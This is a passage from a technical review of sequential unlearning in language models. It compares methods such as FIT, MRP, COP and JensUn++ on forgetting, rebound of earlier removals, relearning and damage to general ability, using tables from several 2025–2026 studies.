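| NPO with KL penalty | 61.2 | 53.0 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
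| ALKN | 62.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

O3, the gated adapter described earlier, is missing because its detectors did not work with the evaluation software.

FIT did best on MMLU in both models and was level with ALKN on GSM8K. Its results across all five models that Xu and colleagues tested are less reassuring than those for Llama-3-8B alone. It lost less than one point on MMLU in every model. On GSM8K it lost 2 points or fewer in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7b-chat and Yi-6B, but 10.6 points in Qwen3-14B and 11.3 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two models that were best at arithmetic to begin with. If strong arithmetic is more fragile, or if weak models have less arithmetic ability to lose, tests on small and old models will make long runs of removals look safer than they are.

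The starting model can matter as much as the method. NPO left Llama-3-8B with 58.4% on MMLU, but it reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, to 23.1% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K. A method that is safe for one version of a model may therefore not be safe for another.

Knowledge the model should have kept declined much more when it was close to the targets than when it was general. FIT's Retain Utility on Llama-3-8B ended at 0.71, so the model was 29% away from the reference on the PCH items it was meant to retain, while its MMLU score was within half a point. Those PCH items are the same types as the deleted ones, and the model had learned them only recently, which may make them easier to lose.

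The damage did not always grow steadily. FIT's Retain Utility on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 120, then stayed almost level to the end. ALKN's declined at every check, from 0.80 to 0.62. With gradient difference, Retain Utility on PCH had fallen to 0.01 by the 60th request but recovered to 0.48 by the 300th, presumably because each request also brought more training on retained data. Xu and colleagues tested MMLU and GSM8K only after the last request, so it is unknown whether general ability dipped and recovered in the same way. Of the two studies, only the ten-book study, despite its faults, tracked general ability step by step.

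### Why MMLU can survive when GSM8K does not

After unlearning by gradient ascent with a KL penalty, Qwen3-14B scored 68.1% on MMLU, which is 78% of the reference model's score after correcting for guessing, but it solved none of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K.

The length of the answers probably explains most of this. MMLU needs only a letter, but a GSM8K answer may take 100 tokens of working, and one bad token can make the rest wrong. If a damaged model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it gets all 100 right about 37% of the time. At 95% per token, it succeeds about 0.6% of the time. Slight damage that lowers scores on single-letter questions by a few points can therefore make almost all long answers wrong.

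The arithmetic score of zero suggests that the model could no longer write usable answers of any kind, so it does not prove that the model had forgotten arithmetic. Even a model that is poor at arithmetic would usually get a few easy problems right, and this model's Retain Utility was also zero. Anyone who removes arithmetic on purpose would therefore also need to test ordinary writing, to tell a successful removal from a broken model.

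MMLU sometimes shows the larger drop. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient difference lowered MMLU to 24.6%, about the score expected from guessing, while CommonsenseQA stayed at 68.7%, against 75.3% for the reference model. Both tests are multiple choice, so the removals probably damaged the model's handling of MMLU's particular question format. The loss of knowledge can therefore be smaller than a low MMLU score suggests. Similar damage to one question format may have affected MBPP and HumanEval results when Zhao and colleagues unlearned kinds of code.

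### Which part of FIT does the work

Xu and colleagues also ran FIT on Llama-3-8B with one component missing at a time.

| Llama-3-8B after 300 requests | Forget Degree | Retain Utility | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6 | 57.0 |
| Without filtering | 0.66 | 0.63 | 64.2 | 55.7 |
| Without layer selection | 0.40 | 0.48 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| Without a choice of algorithm | 0.14 | 0.07 | 62.4 | 14.1 |

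Using a single algorithm for every request was by far the most harmful change. GSM8K again fell much more than MMLU, dropping to a quarter of its former level while MMLU lost only 3 points. Layer selection had a large effect on the PCH scores but not on general ability.

Filtering made little difference. Without it, the model lost about 1.3 points on each general test, not much more than the spread between repeated runs. This only weakly supports the idea that overlapping requests are a main cause of collapse, at least on PCH, where most items describe different people, papers or rumours. Real deletion requests might overlap much more, for instance when thousands of people object to the same leaked document.

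The ablation doesn't show why choosing between algorithms helps. The importance score may correctly identify the requests that need a gentler algorithm, or any mixture of algorithms may work because varying them keeps the updates from lining up. Assigning the same three algorithms to requests at random, in the same proportions, would distinguish these explanations. If the random version worked equally well, developers could skip the score and rotate the algorithms.

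### Fine-tuning after the last request

Xu and colleagues tested whether the deleted items would come back by fine-tuning the unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on retained items, unrelated text, or a mixture of both. FIT had the highest Forget Degree after training on the mixture. After training on only one kind of data, it was competitive but not clearly the best. They also tested whether the items would return when the weights were compressed to 4 bits each, and FIT again did best.

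Models unlearned with gradient ascent or random labels scored near zero throughout. On this scale, that means they stayed broken, even after further training on ordinary data. On a test of forgetting, the same scores might look like perfect resistance to relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also distinguishes collapses after repeated unlearning that relearning can reverse from those it can't.

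Xu and colleagues argue that preventing damage to the model conflicts with preventing recovery of the removed knowledge. Changing very few weights does little harm but may leave part of the target knowledge in the untouched weights, while changing many is harder to reverse and more likely to ruin the model. They chose to update a quarter of the layers, which gave the best balance of the proportions they tried on Llama-3-8B.

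The relearning tests never used the forget set itself, because an attacker was assumed not to have access to private data. That assumption is reasonable for someone's home address but would be a poor one for a skill, because anyone can download thousands of coding exercises or arithmetic problems and train the model on them.

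## When a later removal undoes an earlier one

A removed ability can return without any attacker, because the next removal changes the same model. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*. They used gradient ascent to remove biology, then chemistry, then physics from Llama-2-7B, with text-only questions from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school questions. Removing biology lowered accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. That accuracy then rose to 41.1% after they removed chemistry and to 44.7% after they removed physics.

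The total rebound is 8.4 points, or 30% of the drop caused by the first removal. Guessing scores about 31% on these subjects, so the model went from about 5 points above guessing to about 14. Wu and colleagues report one sequence and don't say how many biology questions they used. With 500 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the total rise is probably real, but neither step is certain on its own.

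### How a step against chemistry can restore biology

Let $U_A$ be the unlearning loss for biology, which is low when the model does badly on biology, and let $U_B$ be the same for chemistry. A layer's gradient is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients and $\eta$ is the step size, a step that serves chemistry changes biology's loss by

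$$\Delta U_A \approx -\eta\; g_A\cdot g_B = -\eta\,\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos(g_A,g_B).$$

When the cosine is positive, removing chemistry makes the model even worse at biology, but when it is negative, $U_A$ rises and the model gets better at biology again.

In an invented model with two weights, the loss gradients are $g_A = (4, 3)$ for biology and $g_B = (-4, 3)$ for chemistry. Both have length 5 and their dot product is −7, so the cosine is −0.28. With a step size of 0.01, the step for chemistry is (0.04, −0.03), which lowers chemistry's loss by 0.25 and raises biology's by 0.07. Both removals lower the second weight, but they move the first in opposite directions. The dot product is negative because the first weight contributes −16 and the second only 9.

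Wu and colleagues compared the gradients for different subjects layer by layer. In the model without biology, the cosine between the biology and chemistry gradients was negative in most layers. After chemistry was removed too, the cosine between the biology and physics gradients was even lower. They conclude that the later removals partly reversed the first.

This fits the rebound but doesn't explain its size. The conflict was stronger before the removal of physics than before the removal of chemistry, yet removing physics restored only 3.6 points, while removing chemistry restored 4.8. The formula also holds only for one small step. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical networks on pairs of tasks and found that the loss of the first task grew as the gradients became more opposed, but it treats gradient overlap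 as a local diagnostic, not a complete theory.

The conflict between the gradients is also odd, because removing two related sciences ought to push the weights in similar directions, which is why damage accumulates in long runs. The answer format may be responsible. If the first removal left the model with a strong preference for answer C, the model would get chemistry questions right most often when the answer was C. Removing chemistry would then push C down and the other letters up, uncovering biology knowledge that the preference had hidden. Wu and colleagues give no breakdown by letter, so this is a guess. But chemistry questions can teach a model little biology, so most of whatever came back must have survived the first removal.

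Training on the retain set could also undo an earlier removal. Wu and colleagues' version of gradient ascent includes training on ScienceQA questions in the same format, which the model should still be able to answer. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that a training step on retained data also reduces the error on forgotten data whenever the ordinary gradients of the two have a positive dot product. Something similar happened in Xie and colleagues' coding experiment, where repairing arithmetic also restored some coding ability.

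### Deleting directions from the hidden state

Wu and colleagues' remedy, Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP), leaves the original weights alone and deletes information as it passes through the model. Between layers, Llama-2-7B represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers. MRP multiplies the hidden state $h$ after a few chosen layers by

$$P = I - Q^{\top}Q,$$

where the rows of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The product $Ph$ is $h$ without its components along those directions. For example, let $h = (2, 1)$ and let the direction to delete be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The component along it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6).

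Applying the same projection again changes nothing, because no component in that direction remains. In general, $QQ^{\top} = I$, so

$$P^2 = I - 2Q^{\top}Q + Q^{\top}(QQ^{\top})Q = I - Q^{\top}Q = P.$$

Two different projections are less well behaved. If $P_A$ deletes direction $a$ and $P_B$ deletes direction $b$, then

$$P_AP_B - P_BP_A = (a\cdot b)\,(ab^{\top} - ba^{\top}).$$

The order of deletion matters unless the two directions are perpendicular or lie along the same line. With $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (1, 2)$, deleting $a$ and then $b$ gives (−0.96, 0.72), while the opposite order gives (0, 0.24). In the first case, deleting $b$ changes the first coordinate, which $P_A$ had set to zero, to −0.96. This value comes entirely from the second coordinate of $h$, so the deleted information is still gone, but later layers again receive a signal in a coordinate that should be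 zero.

MRP avoids this by combining the old and new directions into one perpendicular set and deleting them all at once. The combined set spans the same space whichever removal comes first. The drawback is clear in the small example, where the two directions span the whole space and $h$ becomes (0, 0). In the real model, MRP adds two directions per removal, so four removals use 8 of 4,096. At that rate, 300 removals would use 600, about 15%. The damage could be proportionally greater if retained abilities depend heavily on the deleted directions.

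To limit that cost, MRP chooses its directions carefully:

- It records hidden states on 200 questions to forget and 200 to keep.
- It subtracts from the forget-set states everything that lies along the retained ones.
- It takes the two directions in which the remainder varies most.
- It fine-tunes the directions with an unlearning loss and a retain loss.

The second step could leave little to delete when the target and the retained ability are close. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an open question for harmful and harmless uses of the same knowledge. Coding and arithmetic could pose the same problem.

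The procedure also doesn't guarantee everything the algebra implies. The fine-tuning step adjusts the whole combined set of directions, and the published algorithm does not freeze those from earlier removals, so a later removal could rotate them away from biology. As with Key Space Detection, anyone who can detach the projections can recover the original model.

### How well the projection held

Wu and colleagues removed physics, chemistry, biology and earth science in turn. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and the original model as 1. Their score is the average for two retained subjects minus the average for the removed ones, so a perfect removal scores 1.

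| Llama-2-7B, number of subjects removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 0.585 | 0.603 | 0.529 | 0.387 |
| NPO | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.172 |
| RMU | 0.777 | 0.330 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| O3 | 0.889 | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.785 |
| MRP | 0.950 | 0.878 | 0.896 | 0.905 |

After four removals, MRP's accuracy on the removed subjects was 30%, almost exactly what guessing gives. NPO had the best score after one removal but lost most of it at the second. NPO and RMU kept their accuracy on the retained subjects within 5% of the original, so their low final scores came from correct answers on the removed subjects rather than from general damage to the models. O3's accuracy was 27% on the removed subjects, which is below guessing, and fell by about 20% on the retained ones.

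An average score over all the removed subjects can't show whether the early ones came back or the later ones were never removed. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first backward failure and the second forward failure, and reports both in image classifiers. With SalUn, which trains selected weights on random labels, many classes were forgotten at first and returned later. With other methods, each new removal worked less well than the last. Shi, Xu and colleagues argue that repeated removals amplify changes along shared directions, and that later updates must cancel this growth to keep the weights bounded. But nothing forces the weights to stay bounded, and this cancellation may not have happened in the language models that collapsed in long runs.

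MRP did about as well in other tests. Its score fell from 0.964 to 0.939 over four subjects in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. On biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, its score fell from 0.905 to 0.891 over three removals, while RMU's fell from 0.892 to 0.264.

The evidence on general ability is limited. The two retained subjects, language science and social science, also come from ScienceQA, and MRP normally trains on both. When Wu and colleagues trained on only one and tested on the other, MRP still scored 0.84 and 0.79 after four removals, but accuracy on the removed subjects settled near 40% instead of at chance level. They report no MMLU score, arithmetic test or measure of ordinary writing.

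Deleting four directions per removal instead of two did little visible harm over four removals. The final score was 0.884 instead of 0.905, a difference within the spread between runs. With four directions, however, the score after the first removal was 1.22. That is possible only if the model did worse than guessing on the removed subject or improved on the retained ones, so a model can raise its score by avoiding correct answers.

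### Restricting the next update instead

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, apply projection to the weight updates rather than the hidden states. In the two-weight example, subtracting the part of chemistry's gradient that lies along biology's gradient leaves (−2.88, 3.84). The step then lowers chemistry's loss by 0.23 instead of 0.25 and does not change biology's loss.

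Storing old gradients would take too much memory, so their method, COP, stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on earlier forget sets. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $G$ is the new gradient, COP uses

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

For any input $x$ in the span of the stored directions, $\tilde G x = 0$, so the update can't change how the layer responds to it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, storing one direction takes 4,096 numbers, while storing a full gradient takes nearly 17 million.

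COP also projects the retain gradient, because retain training could otherwise restore what an earlier removal took out. This projection keeps later steps from suppressing an old target further, which Belieni and colleagues regard as needless damage. The protection is exact only for examples whose inputs lie fully within the stored directions at every layer. COP stores a compressed set of directions and doesn't cover paraphrases, so earlier targets can still drift. Each stored direction leaves fewer ways to make the next removal. On TOFU and another unlearning test, RWKU, Belieni and colleagues found that COP preserved more general usefulness than the same unlearning objectives without it, with no weaker forgetting.

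### A falling score that means a broken model

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show a much larger rebound. It removed knowledge of four groups of familiar things from models that answer questions about images. Group A contains animals and planets, B mostly buildings and companies, C films and people, and D mostly people. In LLaVA-7B under gradient ascent, "forget quality" on group A fell from 0.380 just after A was removed to 0.010 after D was removed.

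GPT-4o graded each answer for forget quality, giving 2 points for a clean refusal, 1 for a partial leak or a partly garbled answer, and 0 for either a correct answer or complete nonsense. A falling score can therefore mean that the knowledge returned or that the model broke. The other tests help distinguish these two cases. The retained score measures knowledge of plants, which the model should have kept, and TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions.

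| LLaVA-7B, after removing | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent, forget quality on A | 0.380 | 0.195 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent, retained score for A | 0.120 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Gradient ascent, TruthfulQA | 0.437 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Refusal training, forget quality on A | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Refusal training, retained score for A | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

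The model broke. If its knowledge of animals had returned, it probably wouldn't have failed almost every question about plants, and its TruthfulQA score would not have dropped to zero. Sample answers from the same model under gradient difference also suggest that it broke. After one removal it politely avoided a question about a film's director, and after three more it produced repetitive nonsense. The first removal did much of the damage, leaving a retained score of only 0.12 on questions the original model could answer. Some knowledge may have returned briefly in between, since Li, Chi and colleagues don't say how many of the zeros were correct answers.

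With refusal training, by contrast, each later removal raised forget quality on group A, while the retained score fell by almost half. Every removal trained the model to do the same thing, decline to answer, so the gradients probably pointed in similar directions. Whether a later removal weakens or strengthens an earlier one therefore depends on the method as well as the targets.

Testing fluency separately makes it easier to recognise a true rebound. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) made 100 removals of invented medical and employment records from image-and-text models, and had another model grade the fluency of the answers from 0 to 2. With MMUnlearner, which is designed for such models, fluency averaged 1.80 and accuracy on earlier targets rebounded by an average of 5.45 points per checkpoint, which looks like knowledge returning in a working model. With MANU, which prunes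 neurons, the rebound was only 0.34 points, but fluency was about 0.45, so the model had mostly stopped producing readable text. The rebound figures are somewhat inflated because they count rises and ignore falls, so random variation alone would produce a positive value. The set of earlier targets also grows between checkpoints, so some of the rise may come from newly added records that the method never removed properly.

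### Two orders out of twenty-four

Li, Chi and colleagues repeated their run in the order C, A, B, D. The methods that change the model's weights collapsed again, so the collapse doesn't depend on starting with animals and planets. But individual scores depended heavily on a group's position in the order. Under gradient ascent, forget quality on group C just after its removal was 0.930 when C came first and 0.185 when it came third, probably in large part because a model that has already collapsed can't give a clean refusal.

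The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because they also retuned the training settings. The learning rate for removing C by gradient ascent was twice as high when C came first. The comparison also covers only two of the 24 possible orders of four removals. Only C changed position, while A came before B and D came last in both runs. Wu and colleagues randomized the order over three runs, but they also varied which layers they projected, so their results can't separate the two effects.

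There is a simple reason to expect order to matter. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, analyse a case where each removal $i$ turns weights $w$ into $Mw + b_i$. If the model starts from weights $w_0$ and removals 1 to 4 follow in that order, the final weights are

$$M^4w_0 + M^3b_1 + M^2b_2 + Mb_3 + b_4.$$

If $M$ shrinks every vector to 0.8 of its length, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the first removal's change remains after four removals, while the last removal's change remains in full. Earlier removals therefore fade, much as the removal of biology did. In experiments on image classifiers, how much the order of removals mattered depended on the unlearning method.

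Some systems avoid this problem by never building one removal on another. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trains 50 removal adapters separately, each from the same original model, and then merges them. Its scores were identical in the original, reversed and random orders, as expected of a method that ignores order. Li, Chi and colleagues' own system, LUMoE, keeps a separate refusal adapter for each group and uses another model to choose which to apply. Its scores on earlier groups stayed constant because later removals don't change the earlier adapters.

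These experiments remove school subjects, hazardous knowledge and facts about particular things, rather than skills such as coding and arithmetic. Most of Wu and colleagues' evidence also comes from multiple-choice questions. Removing arithmetic after coding might lower the coding score further by damaging neurons that both skills need, or it might bring coding back if the retain set includes worked solutions and bits of code. A proper test would remove the two skills in both orders with the same settings, and measure coding, arithmetic and ordinary writing after every step.

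## Four topics removed one after another or all at once

None of the experiments above ran that test on two skills, but Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for facts in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They removed the same four topics from three models, both one after another and all at once. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that sequential removal is harder, because errors too small to matter in one round can add up over several. In Peleg and colleagues' results, removing the topics one after another usually did more damage to retained knowledge, but it also usually removed the targets more completely.

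### Questions on both sides of the boundary

The four topics are the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and the conservatorship (a court-ordered guardianship) of Britney Spears. Each has 25 facts. SUITE, the question set that Peleg and colleagues built, asks about every fact in three ways:

- A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart.
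- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question leaves out the name, and asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

The training data contain direct and reverse questions, while indirect questions appear only in the test. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant of any of its questions elicits it. There are 100 facts, so one percentage point is one fact.

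Judging this strictly changes which methods appear to work. When Peleg and colleagues trained RMU on direct questions about *Challenger*, the resulting model answered direct questions on only 4% of the facts, but reverse questions still recovered all of them. Training on reverse questions as well did not help. They left RMU out of the four-topic runs, which used five other methods.

The retain questions fall into 16 tiers, graded by closeness to the topic. For *Challenger*, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. Tier 1 is the *Columbia* disaster, and tier 10 is the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The Salem topic has no tier 0. Half of the questions in tiers 0 to 10 are used for training and the other half for testing, while tiers 11 to 15 are used only for testing. The grading is rough, since *Apollo 11* is in tier 14, further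 out than the bridge. Tiers 11 to 15 are therefore better understood as subjects left out of training than as the most distant subjects.

Two further probes test for damage caused by surface resemblance. One uses words from the topic in another sense, as in questions about the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The other keeps the form of a forget question but changes the subject, for example by asking how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. After RMU training on direct questions, the model produced gibberish for all ten test questions containing "Challenger" but gave plausible answers when the word was in lowercase. It had evidently learned to react to the capitalised token rather than to the topic.

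### Teaching the model to refuse

Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, builds on JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, designed to avoid the violent early updates of other methods. JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea". It measures the distance between the model's probabilities $P$ and the target probabilities $Q$ by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

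$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, the JSD has a limit in both directions: it can't go below 0 or above $\ln 2$.

Its main advantage comes at the start of training. If the model gives probability $q$ to the target token, Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is

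$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for the KL loss}, \qquad q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for the JSD}.$$

At $q = 0.01$, these come to 1.98 and about 0.05. An intact model rarely begins an answer with "No idea", so the KL loss pushes hard from the start. The retain loss can't counteract this at first, because the model still matches the original exactly. The JSD pushes more gently at the start, so the retain loss can begin to counteract it as the model changes.

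JensUn's refusals often turn into gibberish such as "NoNoNo". Singh and colleagues cut the target string to the length of the original answer, so a very short answer may leave only "No" as the target, which could explain the repetition. JensUn++ instead uses a full sentence close to what each model already says when it doesn't know something. For Llama, this is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." In half of the training cases the refusal follows the question directly, and in the other half it follows the first part of the true answer. Without the second kind, 48% of the *Challenger* facts remained accessible, although the training loss was almost zero.

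On retained questions, JensUn++ makes the model match the original model's probabilities, including those behind its mistakes. Gradient difference, NPO and PDU (which treats unlearning as optimisation under constraints) train on the correct answers instead. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget loss $L_f$ and the retain loss $L_r$ with respect to the model's output scores, the combined loss is

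$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r\,L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

If the forget gradient has length 3 and the retain gradient 0.6, then $\alpha$ is about 0.2. This shrinks the forget gradient to about 0.6 too, so the fixed weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ determine which gradient has more influence on the update. Peleg and colleagues switch the rescaling off when either loss is close to zero, because otherwise the training could never start.

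### A level MMLU score and missing neighbours

The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after all four topics were removed one after another, in the order *Challenger*, Salem, Jobs, Spears. "Facts left" is the share of target facts that the model still gave in answer to at least one question. The gibberish column covers answers to forget questions.

| Llama-3.2-3B (scores in %) | Facts left | Gibberish | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
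|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 84.1 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

MMLU stayed within 1 point of its original value under every method. Peleg and colleagues used 2,000 of its questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the test detected no damage. Yet the model lost 61% of its correct answers about the closest retained facts under gradient difference. It lost 12% under JensUn++, or four questions out of 75, which could be noise.

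Gradient difference lowered scores by about 5 points on tiers 1 to 10 and about 10 points on tiers 11 to 15. Distance alone doesn't explain this pattern, because training on related questions from tiers 1 to 10 probably protected those tiers. A developer who tests only subjects that the retain set covers will therefore underestimate the damage elsewhere.

The retain set matters even more for the nearest facts. In a separate run on *Challenger* with no tier 0 questions in the training data, the model trained with JensUn++ refused to say when the shuttle first flew, and its accuracy on tier 0 fell from 44% to zero. When those questions were included, accuracy was 36%. The algorithm was the same in both runs, and only the data defined the boundary between the disaster and the shuttle's ordinary history.

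MMLU scores also failed to reflect the damage in the other two models. In Ministral-3-3B, gradient difference cut accuracy on tier 0 from 38.7% to 12.0%, while MMLU accuracy went from 65.3% to 65.6%. With JensUn++, tier 0 accuracy was 29.3% and 3% of the target facts remained. Gibberish rates on forget questions were 94.1% for gradient difference, 73.2% for JensUn and zero for JensUn++.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the damage reached far beyond the neighbours. PDU left only 3% of the target facts, as few as JensUn++, and lowered MMLU only slightly, from 79.8% to 78.5%. But accuracy on simple general-knowledge questions, answered in the model's own words, fell from 89% to 44%. NPO lowered it to 70%. Another language model compared answers to everyday requests with the original model's. On a scale where 50 means equal quality, PDU scored 8.1 and NPO 12.5. JensUn++ preserved general knowledge but scored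 36.2, so it also made everyday answers somewhat worse.

MMLU misses these losses for two reasons. It has hardly any questions about subjects as narrow as Britney Spears's albums or the nose cap of a shuttle, and its multiple-choice questions can be answered without writing fluently. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, gradient difference, JensUn and SimNPO (a variant of NPO) all scored between 57.5% and 57.7% on MMLU. But on a scale where 0.5 means answers as good as the original model's, JensUn scored 0.48, gradient difference 0.22 and SimNPO 0.10. MMLU also missed the failure of long arithmetic answers in the 300-request runs.

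*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these reasons. The study tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which eight methods had removed hazardous biology, using 352,961 multiple-choice questions at graded distances from that target. Accuracy fell most near the target for all eight methods and recovered with distance for nearly all of them, whereas an earlier evaluation with MMLU had found only minimal losses. Both tests are multiple choice, so format can't explain the difference. MMLU didn't show the larger losses because it lacked the questions near the target.

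### The two arrangements compared

In each method's cells below, the first number is for sequential removal and the second is for joint removal. "Retained" is the average accuracy on all retained questions.

| Sequential / joint (scores in %) | Llama, facts left | Llama, retained | Ministral, facts left | Ministral, retained | Qwen, facts left | Qwen, retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
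| Original model | 95 | 53.2 | 88 | 53.1 | 89 | 52.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38 / 38 | 47.4 / 49.2 | 6 / 36 | 39.9 / 39.2 | 61 / 53 | 40.6 / 44.1 |
| NPO | 29 / 35 | 43.3 / 50.6 | 36 / 62 | 41.4 / 47.4 | 5 / 43 | 30.4 / 49.0 |
| PDU | 33 / 62 | 51.8 / 52.4 | 15 / 64 | 42.2 / 47.0 | 3 / 38 | 29.5 / 50.7 |
| JensUn | 14 / 8 | 50.0 / 51.5 | 4 / 20 | 47.9 / 50.8 | 2 / 4 | 52.5 / 51.7 |
| JensUn++ | 3 / 8 | 51.6 / 51.9 | 3 / 0 | 50.1 / 51.3 | 3 / 10 | 51.0 / 52.6 |

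With JensUn++, sequential removal lowered retained accuracy by 1 to 3 points, while joint removal changed it by −1.8 to +0.6 points. Joint removal left more target facts than sequential removal in Llama and Qwen but fewer in Ministral. These differences are all small. The standard error of a retained accuracy score is a little over 1 point, and a difference between 3 and 8 target facts out of 100 is also weak evidence.

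Joint removal preserved more of the knowledge meant to be kept than sequential removal did in 13 of the 15 pairs, but it also left more of the target facts in 11. The gap was largest for PDU and NPO in Qwen, where sequential removal erased nearly all the target facts and about 40% of the answers meant to be kept, while joint removal erased far less of both.

So joint removal looks more like a milder treatment than a strictly better one. The amount of training doesn't explain this, since both approaches use about the same number of steps. But Peleg and colleagues tuned each method on removing *Challenger* alone, which is the first step of the sequence, and didn't retune them for the joint runs. Stronger settings might have removed more facts in the joint runs and damaged more of the retained knowledge. Singh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they doubled the number of targets in a joint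 removal from 10 to 20 without changing the settings. The share of facts remaining after JensUn rose from 6.1% to 16.9% on ordinary questions, while scores on retained knowledge held up.

A four-step sequence of unlearning requests on news articles also shows a trade-off between forgetting and retention. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), SimNPO's score for retained knowledge fell by 37.1% between the first request and the fourth, while its forgetting score rose from 0.556 to a perfect 1.000. Adding a training term that separates the model's internal representations of the text to forget and the text to retain limited the loss to 3.0%, but the forgetting score then fell from 0.839 to 0.604.

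One likely cause of the extra damage in sequential removal is that the neighbours of earlier topics lose their protection. Each SUITE topic has its own retain set, so training on *Challenger*'s neighbours presumably stops once the sequence moves on to Salem, while joint removal keeps them in the data until the end. If this matters, the first topic's neighbours should lose the most accuracy from sequential removal, and in Llama they did. Averaged over the four older methods, tier 0 accuracy for *Challenger* was 18 points lower after sequential than after joint removal, compared with 7 points for Jobs and 8 for Spears. Each of these topics has only 25 such questions, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

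JensUn++ is an exception. Its average was better after joint removal, but its accuracy on tier 0, the knowledge closest to the targets, was slightly worse. Tier 0 accuracy was 36.0% after joint removal against 38.7% after sequential removal in Llama, 22.7% against 29.3% in Ministral and 33.3% against 37.3% in Qwen. These differences amount to two, five and three questions out of 75, so they may not be real, but they were in the same direction in all three models.

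### Which topics survived

Peleg and colleagues report results by topic only for Llama. Here are the shares of target facts left after the fourth sequential removal.

| Facts left (%) | *Challenger* (1st) | Salem (2nd) | Jobs (3rd) | Spears (4th) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 100 | 100 | 88 | 92 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 76 | 16 | 60 |
| NPO | 20 | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| PDU | 24 | 72 | 20 | 16 |
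| JensUn | 24 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

JensUn++ showed no rebound on the first three topics. It left 12% for Spears, the last topic in the series. Joint removal left the same 12%, so the topic itself is a more likely reason than its position.

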